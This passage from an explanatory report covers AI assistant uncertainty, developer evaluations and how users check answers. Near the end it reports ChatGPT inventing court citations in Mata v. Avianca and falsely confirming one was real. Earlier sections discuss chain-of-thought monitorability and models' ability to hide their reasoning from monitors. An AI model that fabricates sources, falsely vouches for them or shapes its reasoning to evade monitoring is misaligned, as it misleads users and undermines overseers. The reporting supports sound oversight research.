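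Companies also adjust how much their assistants hedge in response to what users like. OpenAI's March 2026 release notes for GPT-5.3 Instant describe fewer unnecessary caveats and dead ends, and less "overly declarative phrasing", in response to user feedback. OpenAI said a later update to GPT-5.6 Sol aimed at more direct answers. Neither announcement includes the accuracy of the answers that lost their caveats. The remaining caveats became more informative if most of those answers were right, but the assistant only sounds surer if the company removed caveats from right and wrong answers alike.

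### What developers can measure

OpenAI tests whether its models follow the *Model Spec*. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of 596 short conversations, each with a note on what counts as compliance. GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the reply passes if the median grade is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the tests, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

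These figures are weak evidence of how well the models express uncertainty. The conversations cover 225 separate points, with an average of fewer than three conversations per point. The grader also judges whether a reply follows the document, not how often answers that begin with "I think" are right. The model that did the grading got the best score, and it may favour replies like its own. Guo and Wolfe themselves warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the tests don't reflect how often each situation comes up in real use.

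Developers have found it harder to measure whether a model's reasons are faithful. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, as saying that the company had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". They say this is because hint tests and similar methods have become less useful on newer models. According to the review of company disclosures described earlier, no leading developer had reported a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests by November 2026.

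OpenAI has focused on monitorability, which is whether someone reading a model's reasoning trace could catch misbehaviour. Its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. In a later post, OpenAI said that its system cards would report monitorability from GPT-5.4 Thinking onwards, along with "controllability", a model's ability to shape or hide its reasoning. The company found that ability to be low in current models, which helps anyone monitoring them.

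Those measures are meant for people who can read the full trace, but the user with the two tablets sees only a summary and a reply. Mayne and colleagues used a prediction test that comes closer to what this user needs, since it evaluates the explanations that models give to users. The researchers reached the same conclusions when they used reasoning traces instead.

### What users report about checking

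Users have little to go on besides the answer, so they have to decide for themselves what to check. In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used an AI assistant at least once a month. 947 said they checked answers some of the time but not always, 39 said they never did, and 14 said they always did.

The 94.7% includes people who checked one answer last year as well as people who check nearly everything, so it doesn't measure what share of answers people check. Other replies suggest that many people check selectively. On a five-point scale of agreement, "I often double-check AI responses for accuracy" averaged 3.41, and "I don't fact-check AI responses unless the information seems obviously false" averaged 3.12. People who check only what seems obviously false will miss errors that look plausible.

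The most common ways of checking were searching online, reading the sources the assistant gave, and seeing what other people online had said. Asking the assistant how confident it was and comparing several assistants were among the least common. Yet 79% rated it as important to know when an assistant was *not* confident about health advice, as did 77% for legal advice, 72% for financial planning, and 59% even for everyday questions such as recipes.

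Users may not think to ask an assistant how confident it is, or they may doubt that the answer would mean much. Models differ so much in calibration that preferring an outside source seems wise.

The survey also shows that people have limited knowledge of how well they judge AI answers. About 81% said an assistant had given them inaccurate information in the past 30 days, and 95.4% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge an answer's accuracy. But people can only report the errors they noticed, and in an experiment by the same researchers, participants rated wrong answers almost as accurate as right ones.

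### What users do when someone is watching

Records of behaviour suggest that people check less than the survey might suggest. In Kim and colleagues' experiment on links, most participants never opened one. A 2025 Pew Research Center study of the everyday web browsing of 900 American adults found that they clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on about 1% of visits to results pages with a summary. These findings don't contradict the survey, because a person who opens one link in 100 does check sometimes. Many searches also involve nothing worth checking, and some people will have clicked an ordinary search result instead.

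Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded what people do in more detail in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. They asked 77 people to rank survival items, summarise an article and plan a trip with help from GPT-4, and planted plausible errors in its replies. A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. They then compared these logs with how many of the planted errors ended up in each person's work.

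People who kept more of the errors tended to skip the task instructions, return to the assistant's reply repeatedly and copy whole sections. Those who kept fewer errors read the task carefully first and edited what they pasted. Some people in the first group hesitated and asked the assistant a follow-up question, which would have looked like checking in a record of the conversation, but they still accepted the false information.

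The study can't show that copying causes overreliance, since people who trust the assistant more, or care less about the task, would probably both copy more and overrely more. Liu and colleagues also told participants to use the assistant and set time limits that made it hard to finish without it. People at home can take longer to check an answer but may have less reason to.

Using logs from real products would avoid the artificial tasks, but it would miss much of the checking users do. Searching online was the most common method in the survey, and a search in another browser tab doesn't appear in the chat log. Surveys, however, probably overestimate checking because people like to appear careful.

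More accurate assistants may also give people less reason to check. Factual errors are 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant, according to an OpenAI figure reported by Android Authority. If 10 answers in 100 used to contain an error, about three would now, and a user would have to check about 30 answers to find one mistake, instead of 10. Checking less could be reasonable for recipes, but the remaining errors may include some about medicines.

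### Invented citations in court

Court records contain some of the clearest cases of people relying on answers they hadn't checked. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. The lawyers kept defending the citations after the court questioned whether the cases existed.

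The lawyer did try to check, but used the same source that had produced the error. Looking up the citation in a legal database would have been easy and would have settled the question. The case shows that a user may not check an answer properly even when checking is easy and the stakes are high.

Such court cases can't show how often assistants invent citations, because they come to light when an opponent or a judge looks for a decision and can't find it. The record leaves out lawyers who check their citations before filing and those whose invented citations nobody has noticed. Invented decisions are also unusually easy to expose, whereas someone has to read a real decision to find out that an assistant misstated what it held.
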